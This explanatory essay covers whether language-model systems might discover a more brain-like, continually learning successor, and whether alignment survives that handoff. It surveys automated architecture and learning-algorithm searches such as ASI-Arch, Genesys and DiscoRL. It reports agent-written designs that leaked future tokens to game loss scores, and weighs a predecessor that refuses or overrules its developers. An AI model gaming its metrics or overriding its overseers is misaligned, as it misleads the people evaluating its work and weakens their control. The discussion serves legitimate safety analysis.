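# Language models discovering a more brain-like successor, and whether alignment survives the handoff

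## The scenario and the two kinds of AI system it involves

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are language-model systems, a category that includes ChatGPT and Claude. Each is built around a neural network that engineers train to predict human text, then train further and connect to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Many people in the field expect such systems to take over most of the work of AI research. A smaller group expects the technology itself to change at some point, to a kind of AI that learns as a brain does, continually and from few examples. In the scenario that combines these expectations, language-model systems come to do most AI research, and that research then produces the new kind of system, which overtakes both the systems that discovered it and the people in charge of them.

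The predecessor is the language-model system that makes the discovery, and the successor is the system it discovers. The handoff is the period in which the most capable and consequential AI work passes from the predecessor to the successor. Developers have spent years getting language-model systems to behave well, with real but incomplete success. Whether any of that success would survive the handoff depends a good deal on how the two systems differ internally.

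### How developers build a language-model system

A neural network is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the longest stage of training, the network receives text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

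Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which trains a system to produce what a person produced in the same situation. The network writes by predicting what a person would write, so if people tended to write X after Y, it comes to do the same. It picks up chemistry, French and the habit of apologising all at once, because all of them are in the text.

Two further stages of training make this text predictor useful. In one, people (or other models working from written principles) compare answers, and training adjusts the weights to favour the kind of answer they prefer. In the other, reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a test, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This doesn't require anyone to demonstrate a solution, so the network can learn methods that no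 person showed it.

After training, developers usually freeze the weights and release the system. In use, it works from its context window, the text it can take in at one time, and it may also write notes to files and read them back later. None of this changes the network. Continual learning goes further than such notes, making lasting changes to what a system knows and can do while it is in use. Developers don't have to freeze the weights. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has updated its coding model from live use as often as every five hours. But training a network on new experience often damages older skills, and it is unclear what the network should learn from most working sessions.

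### What Byrnes means by brain-like AGI

The term comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which people use to mean many different things. Byrnes thinks an AGI should be able to do what groups of humans can do when they found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, without a more intelligent being assigning their tasks and fixing their mistakes. A reader objected that almost no individual human would meet this standard. Byrnes answered that he meant it as an example of something AI plainly could not yet do, and that his definition is looser. He sees general intelligence as less about knowing things than about being able to work out what one doesn't know.

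The machine he has in mind has four main parts. A world model holds what the system has learned about its surroundings, including which events tend to follow others. It starts nearly empty and improves whenever one of its predictions turns out wrong. A planner uses the world model to simulate possible courses of action, and a value function estimates how well each would turn out. A reward function scores what actually happens. A designer has to write the reward function for an artificial system, whereas evolution supplied the one in people, which scores pain badly and a friend's approval well.

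Take a system that is considering whether to ask a colleague for help. The world model fills in the likely result, the value function rates it, and if the rating beats the alternatives the system goes ahead. Some reward arrives, or fails to. In the textbook version of what comes next, temporal-difference learning, the system computes an error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value it had put on its situation beforehand, r is the reward it received, V(s′) is the value of the situation it ended up in, and γ is a number just below one that makes distant rewards count for less. A positive δ means that things went better than expected, so the system raises its estimate and becomes readier to do the same again. This goes on for as long as the system runs.

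Nobody has built such a system at human level. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go purely by playing against itself, illustrates the general style. The human brain is the reason to think a full version is possible. Byrnes regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, made up of about 100 million similar units that start with random settings, and the design for the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome. With that one design, unmodified, humans invented farming, computers and rockets. How the units work is an open question. There are dozens of conflicting theories, and they have produced only toy simulations.

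### Where the two differ

| | Language-model system | Brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of ability | Mostly imitation of human text, plus reinforcement on checkable tasks | Its own experience, by way of a world model and planning |
| Data needed | Trillions of words | Something like what one person meets in growing up |
| Learning after release | Weights usually fixed; notes and memory files fill some of the gap | Never stops |
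| Source of motives | Human text, then feedback and reinforcement | The reward function, as experience works it out |

Byrnes defends the top row against the objection that people also learn from other people. He argues that they do so differently. A listener who hears something baffling says "huh?" instead of starting to say the same thing in the same circumstances. A person can predict what a friend would say without starting to say it too, whereas a language model in pretraining learns to say what it learns to predict. He also points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without a grammatical language to copy. A language model trained on data without grammar would not be expected to invent one.

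The gap in data is large by any estimate, though the exact figure is questionable. Flapping Airplanes, a startup working on AI that needs less data, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. A rough word count gives a similar answer, since a child might encounter about a hundred million words before adulthood and a large model trains on ten trillion or more. But that count leaves out everything the child sees and touches, and everything evolution put in place before birth. It also ignores that the model learns something about far more subjects than the child does. Sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of data or experience, is hard to measure even without these problems. Byrnes finds talk of it misleading because people often do things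 that nobody has done before, and it is hard to say how many samples that took.

Running a restaurant is an example of a job where continual learning would make a difference. Someone who thinks in terms of language models would probably propose collecting the emails and files of people who have run restaurants well, or building a simulated restaurant and training the model in it. Human owners instead learned by opening a restaurant, making mistakes and getting better. Byrnes expects one brain-like design to learn different jobs this way, without a special project for each. One of his critics accepts the contrast but doubts that it matters much, because a capable enough AI could carry out such a project itself, quickly and cheaply. That reply works for jobs that have the necessary data or can be simulated, but less well for other jobs.

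The bottom row matters most for safety. A language-model system gets much of its decency from absorbing how considerate people write, and later training selects for that side of it. A brain-like system doesn't get this from its learning method. Its goals depend on its reward function and its history, so designers who want it to care about people have to find a reward function that produces caring.

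Real systems don't fit neatly into the table's columns. The more reinforcement learning a language-model system gets, the further it moves toward the right-hand column, because more of its ability, and presumably more of its motivation, comes from reward and less from imitation.

### Four claims that can fail separately

It is easy to accept or reject the scenario whole. It has at least four parts:

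1. Language-model systems come to do most AI research, which means that they propose the experiments, implement them, run them and interpret the results.
2. There is a learning method far more efficient than the one behind language models, and it is simple enough for someone to find.
3. Language-model systems find it, and people do not get there first.
4. The system that results overtakes its predecessor.

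If AI research is automated but no better method turns up, the research produces stronger language-model systems. Any problems then arise within one paradigm, meaning a family of systems that share a basic learning method, where experience with one system carries over to the others. Alternatively, people might find a better method, with language models helping as a good software library does, which is roughly what Byrnes predicts. The successor then comes from a human research group, and how well the older systems behaved has little effect on it. Language-model systems could also find the method without dramatic consequences, if the new kind of system turns out to be good at controlling robots but mediocre at everything else.

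The claims are not independent, and some work against others. Better automated research makes language-model systems more likely to make the discovery, but it also improves those systems, which makes them harder to overtake. If they improve enough, language models reach superintelligence (AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field) before any rival emerges, and the successor arrives in a world that already has superintelligence. Byrnes does not believe that language models will get that far, though he grants that he could be wrong and does not want to discourage anyone from planning for it. The scenario therefore needs language models that are good enough to make a fundamental discovery but still well short of what the discovery makes possible. This is a narrower range of ability than it first appears, but the scenario is coherent, since a person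 in a laboratory can invent a machine that outperforms people.

### Replacement, hybrid or gradual change

Language models could give way to a successor through replacement, a hybrid or gradual change, so there may be no clean break. In a replacement, the new system starts from random weights and learns by its own method, and the old network contributes only the research that led to it. In a hybrid, developers combine the two. A brain-like learner might start with a pretrained language model as part of its world model, or a language-model system might pass certain problems to a brain-like learner. Under gradual change, no single step looks like a switch. Each year's systems learn a bit more during use and rely a bit less on imitation, until "language model" is a misleading name for them.

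There is a decent commercial argument for the hybrid. Early versions of a new method will be weak, and companies that own very good language models will want to use the two together, if only to see returns sooner. Almost every learning method so far has also allowed some mixing of imitation and reinforcement. Byrnes disagrees. He imagines a clever person with a module in her brain that makes her repeat, by reflex, whatever she heard others say in the same situation, and he thinks it would get in the way of her understanding. But this example covers only one way of mixing. An engineer could use a language model to supply the successor with predictions, or with a library to read, without the reflex.

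One advocate of gradual change points out that humanity built up its knowledge through teaching as well as lifelong learning, with each generation learning what it could and then teaching the next from a better starting point. Similarly, a developer could let a million copies of a model gather a week of experience each, then train the next model on the results. Byrnes expects that a model trained on its own conclusions would also lock in its mistakes and get worse over many rounds. This decline seems much less certain if the conclusions are first checked by experiment and by people, as they are in science.

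These distinctions determine what a successor can inherit. A hybrid may contain the predecessor's weights, along with any good habits stored in them, and gradual change gives developers many chances to notice that something has shifted. A replacement lacks both the inherited weights and the chances to catch problems along the way.

### Who has proposed it, and who has put money on it

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said something close to the central claim. On 14 February 2026 he spoke to more than 1,000 students at the opening of TreeHacks, Stanford's student hackathon. Asked which part of AI now looked as undervalued as OpenAI had in 2016, he bet that there was another architecture still to find, as big a gain as transformers had been over LSTMs, and added that models were finally smart enough to help find it. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI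 integration at TreeHacks* (2026) covers the event but omits this exchange, which comes from a recording of a talk whose other lines match the article's quotations, including the prediction that current sophomores would graduate into a world with AGI.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took the remark as an admission that making language models bigger will not lead to AGI. Marcus is right that Altman had claimed fourteen months earlier to know how to build AGI, and that he did not claim in this talk to have found the new architecture. But the rest of the talk does not support Marcus's reading. Altman expected AGI within a couple of years anyway and was describing a further gain that AI would help to find. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he said in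 a later Stanford talk that betting against the scaling of language models was "quite misguided", but allowed that they still seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement.

Altman's comparison, taken literally, also implies only a better system within the same paradigm. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, lets each position in the text draw directly on all the earlier ones. The change made a huge practical difference, but both kinds of network learned language by predicting text and adjusting weights to reduce the error. Altman may have meant more than that, but his one-line answer to a student's question is too short to tell.

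Jerry Tworek has the more specific plan. He led the work on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026), and left in January 2026 after about seven years, saying he could no longer do the research he wanted there. His company, Core Automation, wants to be "the most automated AI lab in the world" and plans to begin by automating its own research, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It aims to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than transformers. Its stated goal is a model that needs 100 times less data and learns continuously from experience. Early in the year, Tworek sought $500 million to $1 billion. By August, Axios (2026) reported, a regulatory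 filing put the figure at up to $500 million, and the company had hired from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

So one company is trying to do the first three items on the list, roughly in order. A hundredfold saving in data would be a great achievement, but it would still leave the model 1,000 to 10,000 times less efficient than a person, if Flapping Airplanes's estimate is right. Also, Byrnes's brain-like AGI is a kind of reinforcement learner, so an algorithm that goes "beyond" reinforcement learning might be a different machine from the one he describes.

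Other new companies are pursuing only one half of the scenario, either a better learning method or AI that does the research. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to pursue human-like data efficiency and is open to dropping gradient descent, the weight-adjusting procedure behind nearly all of today's AI. Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs wants systems that adapt efficiently to the task at hand; she told Fortune (2026) that the current architecture was showing "saturation". Both companies are looking for a better learning method, but neither approach requires AI to discover it. Discovery Loop, whose founders include Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, plans to automate the whole experimental cycle, running thousands of experiments in parallel and starting with machine learning and its own technology. Its published plan doesn't mention a successor to language models. An automated laboratory of that sort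 could find one anyway, or it could spend years only making transformers cheaper.

The money shows that experienced researchers take these ideas seriously enough to leave good jobs for them. It is weak evidence that the ideas will work, since an investor can sensibly back a project with a small chance of a very large return, and the goals in a fundraising pitch have yet to be achieved.

Byrnes raises the scenario as an objection to his own view. He expects a sudden break when brain-like AGI arrives, but if language-model agents discover it, the break could be just one more step in the automation of AI research. He doubts that they will, because he expects language models to remain research tools, like search engines and programming libraries. By early 2026 he allowed that they had probably progressed further than he would have guessed, but he still thought they struggled more the further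 a task was from anything in their training. He also says he is not sure how much it matters to him whether they make the discovery. Plenty of people already work on the dangers of language models, and he worries more about the world after the change of paradigm, whoever or whatever brings it about.

### Why an aligned predecessor does not settle the matter

If language-model systems do make the discovery, they will be present while the successor's design is still open, so it matters what they are like. The optimistic view is that developers only need to align the predecessor, the language-model system, and it will then align the successor. Alignment here means that a system reliably tries to do what people would, on reflection, want from it. Alignment continuity is the degree to which the predecessor's good behaviour, and people's grounds for trusting it, also hold for the successor.

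Even if the predecessor is honest, careful and well disposed towards people, its successor may not be. The predecessor's good conduct comes from weights shaped by human text and human feedback. The successor starts without those weights and learns in a way that does not copy people's behaviour, so it will behave well only if someone works out how to make it do so. Byrnes has spent years trying to understand how the brain's reward function gives rise to friendship and conscience, and he reports progress but no solution. A well-meaning predecessor could therefore write a reward function that looks right but produces a ruthless system. Byrnes also suspects that by the time anyone has AI of the new kind to experiment on, making it more powerful will be much easier than making it safe.

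If developers ask a well-behaved predecessor for the algorithm first and the safety work later, it might follow the instruction and deliver the algorithm. If it refuses, it has started to overrule the people it works for, which many would count as an alignment failure. Knowing that the predecessor is well-behaved doesn't settle which response people should prefer.

Human brains offer a reason for hope. They run on reward and planning, yet most people do not turn out ruthless. Some reward function must therefore be compatible with decency, at least in a creature with a human upbringing. A well-aligned predecessor that is good at research might be better placed than anyone to find it.

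Even if it succeeds, people would need some way to tell. Most of the evidence for trusting a current model comes from testing a fixed set of weights and then observing copies of those weights in use. A system that never stops learning can pass every test in March and by June have skills, and perhaps aims, that it did not have during testing. The predecessor's good record does not help with this problem, because its weights stayed fixed.

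## How language-model agents search for new architectures and learning algorithms

For about ten years, researchers have used programs to help design neural networks. In the older method, neural architecture search, people chose a set of components and a program tested combinations of them. A language model can write code for designs that go beyond any preset list of components. Since 2025, several groups have built systems that let a model write a design, train the resulting network and use the results in its next attempt. These systems are small working versions of the automated AI research that the scenario starts from.

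Some of these systems search for new architectures. An architecture, such as the transformer, specifies which calculations a network performs and in what order. Others search for new learning algorithms, the procedures that adjust the network's weights. Nearly all of these systems start from a good human design and try to improve on it.

### One turn of the loop

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searches for less compute-intensive alternatives to the transformer. In a transformer, each position in a text draws on all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation for this step. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a fixed-size memory that it updates at each position. The goal was to outperform DeltaNet, a linear-attention network designed by humans.

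The system begins each turn by picking one of the ten best designs so far. It then gives a language model that design's code and results, four other designs for comparison, and the three notes from the literature that best match the weaknesses of the last design. The researchers had condensed about 100 papers into some 150 such notes. Under the instructions, the new design must fit into the existing code, its computation must not grow with the square of the text's length, and it must not use later words to predict earlier ones.

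The model then writes the new code together with a short statement of the idea behind it, because code written separately tends not to match the idea. Another model compares the idea with the five most similar ones in the records and rejects it if it is a superficial variant. The system also checks the code for faults. If the design passes, the system uses it to train a small network of 20 million parameters (weights) on a billion tokens. When the code crashes, a debugging agent reads the error message and tries to fix the code.

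After training, the system computes a score:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + J]

Δ_loss is the improvement over DeltaNet in training loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. Δ_benchmark is the improvement on a set of standard tests. σ is an S-shaped function that flattens large differences so that one extreme value cannot dominate. J is a language model's score from 0 to 1 for novelty, efficiency and elegance.

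Finally, a model writes an analysis of the result, comparing the design with its parent and the parent's other variants. The system stores the analysis and starts the next turn. It updates its pool of the 50 best designs in batches, but leaves the pool unchanged for the first 200 experiments so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

One third of that score is a language model's rating, which counts for more late in the search, when the flattened terms hardly change. Xu and colleagues intended this, but there is some reason to doubt such ratings. In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) found almost no correlation in their own system, Genesys, between a reviewing model's rating of a proposal and how well the finished design performed. That comparison covers only proposals that had passed review, so the reviewer may still have kept out the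 worst ones. ASI-Arch's judge also sees more than a proposal. Still, experiments seem to be a much better guide than a model's ratings.

Experiments can mislead too, because a search will exploit any flaw in its scoring. For example, a network will predict the next word very well if it can see that word. ASI-Arch discards any design whose loss falls more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that information has leaked. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* that models produced such leaks several times while the team was developing its system. The team responded by freezing the evaluation settings and making the network predict one token at a time during the final test.

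### Small trials first

Training a large model for every idea would take too much compute, so these systems try ideas on tiny networks and promote the ones that do well. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments at 20 million parameters, which took about 10,000 GPU hours, or under six GPU hours each. About three quarters of these designs (1,350) beat DeltaNet and passed the filters, so the first test was not very selective. The researchers retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art at that size. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU hours.

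FusionGatedFIRNet went through all three stages. Like many of the best candidates, it sends information along several paths, some covering nearby words and one using DeltaNet's long-range memory. It gives each path a gate that can open or close independently, whereas in other designs using one path more meant using the others less. It also adjusts how long the memory keeps information. The table gives its average accuracy, in per cent, on the seven tests common to all three stages. The last row is calculated from the published scores for each test.

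| Size and training data | DeltaNet | FusionGatedFIRNet | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 36.23 | 39.37 | 3.14 |
| 340 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 41.16 | 44.02 | 2.86 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 57.23 | 58.67 | 1.44 |

The lead is real at every stage but halves at the last. If it kept shrinking at that rate, little would remain at the size of a commercial model, although three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

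The paper's headline comparison is between FusionGatedFIRNet and Mamba2, a strong human design. Averaged over all 14 accuracy tests at the largest model size, FusionGatedFIRNet beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points and Mamba2 beat DeltaNet by 0.34, which is the basis for the claim that FusionGatedFIRNet's gain was nearly three times Mamba2's. Both gains are small. Results on eight of the 14 tests had also guided the search. FusionGatedFIRNet led DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those eight and by 0.25 on the six that the search had never used.

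Scores like these are also noisy. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, beat the original at both smaller sizes but scored 0.58 points below it at 1.3 billion parameters. Picking the best of five finalists partly selects for luck, so their average is a fairer measure of the method. The five beat DeltaNet by 0.56 points on average, and one of them scored below Mamba2.

In the comparison, every design trained on the same amount of text but not with the same amount of computing. Xu and colleagues found that the five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore train DeltaNet for longer, which might well close the gap in performance.

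The result is still nontrivial, because the agents wrote working designs in a field where people publish papers about gains of this size. The system also summarised what its best designs had in common and applied it to three other families of network, which improved by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points at 340 million parameters. The family most similar to DeltaNet improved the most.

Xu and colleagues also found that the number of record-setting designs grew almost linearly as the experiments went on, which they take as evidence that more computing reliably produces more discoveries. But the number of designs that beat a fixed threshold can keep rising even if the best one never improves. Their better evidence is that the average loss of the 50 best designs kept falling after the combined score had flattened.

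A language model sorted the components of every design by where the idea came from. Notes on human papers supplied 51.7% of them, analysis of earlier experiments supplied 38.2%, and 10.1% were original. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was 6.6%. These designs mostly used standard parts (gates and convolutions) and rarely exotic ones. This reliance on known parts matters for whether such a search could leave its own paradigm, but it is sensible for the narrower goal of improving DeltaNet, and a human expert would probably do the same.

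The notes may not need to come from people either. In a later pair of short runs, the researchers gave one run the original notes and the other a set that GPT-5.5 had compiled by searching the literature. The run with GPT-5.5's notes scored 2.55 and the other scored 2.52, out of a maximum of 3. One run of each is not enough to show which notes are better, but GPT-5.5's were evidently good enough to use.

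### Building a design part by part

Genesys, from the Allen Institute for AI and Dartmouth College, searches a wider range of designs. It starts from five human designs, including a standard transformer and Mamba2, and stores each as a tree of code units. The agents change one unit of an existing design 75% of the time, merge two designs 20% of the time, and start from scratch 5% of the time. One model proposes a design and a second reviews it. Coding starts only if the reviewer's rating is high enough.

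Writing the code one unit at a time makes valid code much more likely. Suppose a design has ten units and the model gets each one right half the time. If it writes the whole design at once, all ten must be right together, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average. If the system tests each unit separately and keeps the good ones, it needs about 20 attempts, each at a single unit. Real units depend on one another, so the actual advantage is smaller, but it is still large. In a test on 100 proposals, the full method produced valid code 92% of the time, about 86 percentage points more often than asking a model for the design directly. Without the automatic checker, which confirms among other things that the network can run and learn, the figure dropped to 30%.

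The agents produced 1,162 designs, and 1,062 of them got through training and testing. As in ASI-Arch, most designs got only a small-scale trial. The planned trials ranged from a thousand networks with 14 million parameters, each trained on 0.7 billion tokens of text, to five networks with 350 million parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens. Language-model fees averaged $28.63 per design, mostly for writing code, and came to roughly $33,000 in total. That excludes the cost of the 64-GPU cluster used for training.

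Cheng and colleagues report that the discovered designs beat the human ones on six of nine tests at 350 million parameters, but the six wins were spread across five networks, each of which lost on most of the other tests. The discovered design with the best average across all nine tests, a transformer variant called Geogate, scored 61.81, compared with 61.78 for the ordinary transformer. At 125 million parameters, the best discovered design and the best human one were 0.02 points apart. The agents' designs are better described as matching human designs than as outperforming them.

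Genesys provides good evidence that the loop itself helps improve designs. Over the first 500 designs, the average quality of recent designs rose by 5.87 points. When the researchers hid the experimental results, so that the system picked parent designs without knowing how they had performed, it rose by 1.69 points. Removing the literature had a smaller effect, reducing the improvement over the first 300 designs from 4.10 points to 3.37. After a thousand designs, the improvement had begun to level off. The agents ran on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, so a repeat with current models might go further.

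### Where the search stalled

Si and colleagues, at Stanford, dropped most of this machinery. They gave a language model a working program, asked it to suggest changes in plain language, and built an automatic system that turned each suggestion into code and ran it. The model could suggest anything from different settings to a new architecture. One task was to train a small, 124-million-parameter transformer to a given accuracy as quickly as possible. The other was to improve the reinforcement learning that teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems.

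Their search runs in rounds of 50 or 80 ideas, called epochs. The first round consists of fresh ideas. In each later round, the system gets some of the ideas by showing the model earlier ones that beat the baseline and asking for variants that combine their strengths. It gets the rest by showing the model a random selection of earlier ideas and asking for something completely different. Variants start as half of the ideas, and their share then grows. In a test with GPT-5 on the first task, this method did clearly better than asking for the same number of ideas without showing the model any results.

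The baseline for the mathematics task was GRPO, a widely used algorithm. Under GRPO, the network answers the same problem many times, and training strengthens an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. Clipping and reweighting keep each update from changing the network too much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler formula without clipping or reweighting did better in this set-up, and then tuned the settings. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student on a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8%.

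The model scored 0.6 points higher than the students, but this is weak evidence that it did better. The score was the highest accuracy at any moment of training, across hundreds of attempts, and that measure favors whoever makes more attempts. On the other task, the search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, still far slower than the best human entry on a public leaderboard, which took 2.1 minutes. That comparison is uneven, because entrants on the leaderboard build on one another's records, whereas the search had ten rounds from a basic starting point.

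Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 all had the same number of rounds, but only Opus kept improving on its best result as the rounds went on. The other two stalled early, and Sonnet reached its best result, 69.4%, at epoch 2. Opus is the more capable of the two Anthropic models, so stronger models might stall later, though three models are weak evidence.

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) uses 10,000 experiments to study whether agents invent anything or only adjust settings. It treats this question as central because an agent that only adjusts settings offers little beyond older tuning software. Si and colleagues had a language model classify their agents' ideas. On the mathematics task, more than 95% of Opus's ideas needed new code rather than new settings, compared with 59% of Sonnet's. Yet Sonnet's best result on that task came from tuning, and Opus's best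 new algorithm reached only 61.6%. On the other task, Opus's best result came from new code, by a slight margin. The agents therefore do propose real algorithmic changes, but adjusting settings sometimes works better.

Some of the proposals closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the agents had no tool for looking up literature. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can work near the frontier of research, which seems fair. It also means that people had the same ideas at about the same time.

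Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to propose better ideas, using the result of each experiment as the reward. The average result on the mathematics task rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best result in each round did not improve. On the other task, the model increasingly proposed one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard normalisation step for another or averaging the network's weights over recent stages of training. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a round at the start and 119 by the end. Complicated ideas are more likely to produce code that fails, and failed code received a reward of zero. The model's reasoning before each proposal also became steadily shorter.

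This result is a problem for training a great inventor by ordinary reinforcement learning, because research depends on the best idea in a hundred, and the average of the other 99 hardly matters. The model also practised on only one problem at a time, which is unlikely to have helped. *DiscoGen* (2026) addresses this shortage of problems with a program that generates large numbers of algorithm-discovery tasks, which experts are slow to write by hand. More varied tasks could make it harder for a model to rely on two safe tricks, but they would not by themselves change a reward that favours the average.

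In all these systems, people designed the search procedure, including how many ideas to try per round, which old designs to show the model and when to stop exploring. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets the agent make more of these decisions. It keeps a database of past ideas and how they descend from one another, and a new agent can query this database before deciding where to search next. People still supply the problem and a way to score answers, and much of the skill in human research lies in choosing those.

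### From architectures to data and learning algorithms

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), by many of the researchers behind ASI-Arch, describes a more general system that uses one loop for three jobs: designing architectures, cleaning training data and improving reinforcement learning. Its architecture results are the same as ASI-Arch's, including the individual scores. However, it gives the training data for the largest networks as 100 billion tokens, while the ASI-Arch paper gives 15 billion. It is unclear which figure is right, but the comparison between designs holds either way if they all received the same amount of data.

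To improve the training data, the agents wrote rules for cleaning different kinds of academic web text. They looked at samples, listed problems such as leftover web formatting and broken fragments, and drafted instructions for removing them. To test a draft with little compute, the system cleaned 500 documents, and a model graded 50 before-and-after pairs. The researchers then cleaned the whole collection and trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The average score on 18 tests rose from 40.17 with the original text to 44.13 with the cleaned text.

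The largest gains were in tests of knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where random guessing scores about 25%, the score rose from 27.5% to 46.1%. Some other scores dropped, including one for common-sense sentence completion. The best rival collection made by people averaged 42.42, so the agents' advantage over it was 1.71 points rather than 3.96. Even so, this is probably the most immediately useful of the three results, because developers can train any model on cleaner text without changing anything else.

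The reinforcement-learning search ran for 300 rounds and started from GRPO. Ten of its algorithms beat GRPO on a model of 4 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues report that three of these held up across all the subjects they tested on a model of 14 billion. One of the new algorithms replaces the comparison with the group's average by a series of comparisons between pairs. In simplified form, an answer with reward rᵢ, in a group of n answers, receives the advantage

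Aᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ tanh(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. An answer then gets credit for beating many others, and a single extreme reward cannot swamp the rest. The algorithm also skips some of the updates for the most influential tokens, to stop the network from fixating on particular words.

The best variants raised accuracy from 67.5% to 80.0% on one mathematics competition and from 20.0% to 31.7% on the 2024 AIME. The AIME has only 30 questions, so the gain there is three and a half questions. On a larger set of olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 51.0%. These improvements are still bigger than any in the architecture results.

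*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a similar search that also found variants that beat GRPO. Its operators could steer it in plain language, for instance by asking for algorithms that shorten a model's answers without making them worse. According to the paper, the main obstacle is that every candidate needs a complete training run and a standard set of tests, so a fixed budget limits both the number of ideas and the follow-up experiments that would explain why one worked. ASI-Arch could screen an architecture in six GPU hours partly because testing a very small network already gives some information about the architecture, whereas an algorithm for teaching mathematics has to be tested on a network that can already do some mathematics.

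All of these algorithms train a language model that has already learned from human text. They change how it improves after that by keeping better track of rewards.

### A learning rule that no language model wrote

A different method produced a result much closer to the brain-like side of the scenario. A team at Google DeepMind published a machine-discovered reinforcement-learning rule in *Nature* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), and they call their approach DiscoRL. The rule came from meta-learning, which means training a system to learn well rather than to do a particular task. No language model proposed the rule.

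A population of agents plays many games, and every agent changes its behaviour according to the same rule, which is a neural network. An outer training process measures how much reward the agents earn after using the rule and adjusts the rule's weights to increase that reward. After enough repetitions, the rule becomes a general method for learning from experience, which a new agent can use in a game the rule wasn't trained on.

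In the textbook method from the previous section, the designer tells the agent to predict the value of its situation. DiscoRL agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody fixed in advance, and the rule determines what these are about. When the researchers examined these predictions, they found useful information that people had not thought to ask for, including signs of large upcoming rewards and of how undecided the agent would soon be.

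The discovered rule did better than all existing human-made rules on the Atari benchmark, a standard set of 57 video games. *Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the article, gives the rule's score as 13.86, where 1 is the level of a human player. This score averages the middle half of the results, so a few extreme scores don't distort it. The rule also worked in games outside the benchmark, including NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon adventure. A second version, which the team developed on a wider range of games, performed even better.

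This matters for the scenario because the machine discovered a rule for learning from experience, which a brain-like system would need, though the rule would be only part of such a system. In games, the score is clear and an agent can fail millions of times, so a rule that earns high scores there may still need far more practice than a person does. The researchers also set the general framework in advance, and the machine found the rule within it.

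Language models can search for learning rules too. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, to improve algorithms for games with several players. The search starts by prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro to modify the code of a standard algorithm. It then runs the new version on small games and measures how much a perfect opponent could win against it. The lower that amount, the more likely the version is to be selected for further modification.

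A language model writes its learning rule as a program that a person can read line by line, whereas DiscoRL's rule is a set of weights, and the team had to run further analyses to learn what it was doing. This difference could matter for safety. But the two methods can be combined. A language-model agent could write the code for a meta-learning experiment, choose the games and run it, as the human team did. The successor might then have a learning algorithm that neither the agent nor anyone else can read.

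### Searching for data efficiency and continual learning

The searches described here had modest goals compared with the hundredfold saving in data that Core Automation wants, though some reward data efficiency in a small way. Every ASI-Arch candidate trains on the same billion tokens, so a lower loss means the network learned more from the same text. ASI-Evolve's cleaning rules also help a model learn more from a fixed amount of text, but they do it by improving the text, which is different from learning quickly from noisy input, as a child does.

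A popular public project by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, comes closer to a general test. An agent edits the training program of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) uses the project as a testbed and adds a statistical model that estimates which experiments are worth running. The paper points out that because the training time is fixed, an improvement has to come from processing more tokens or learning more from each one. Only learning more from each token is data efficiency, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two, so an agent can do well by making the code faster, which is often easier.

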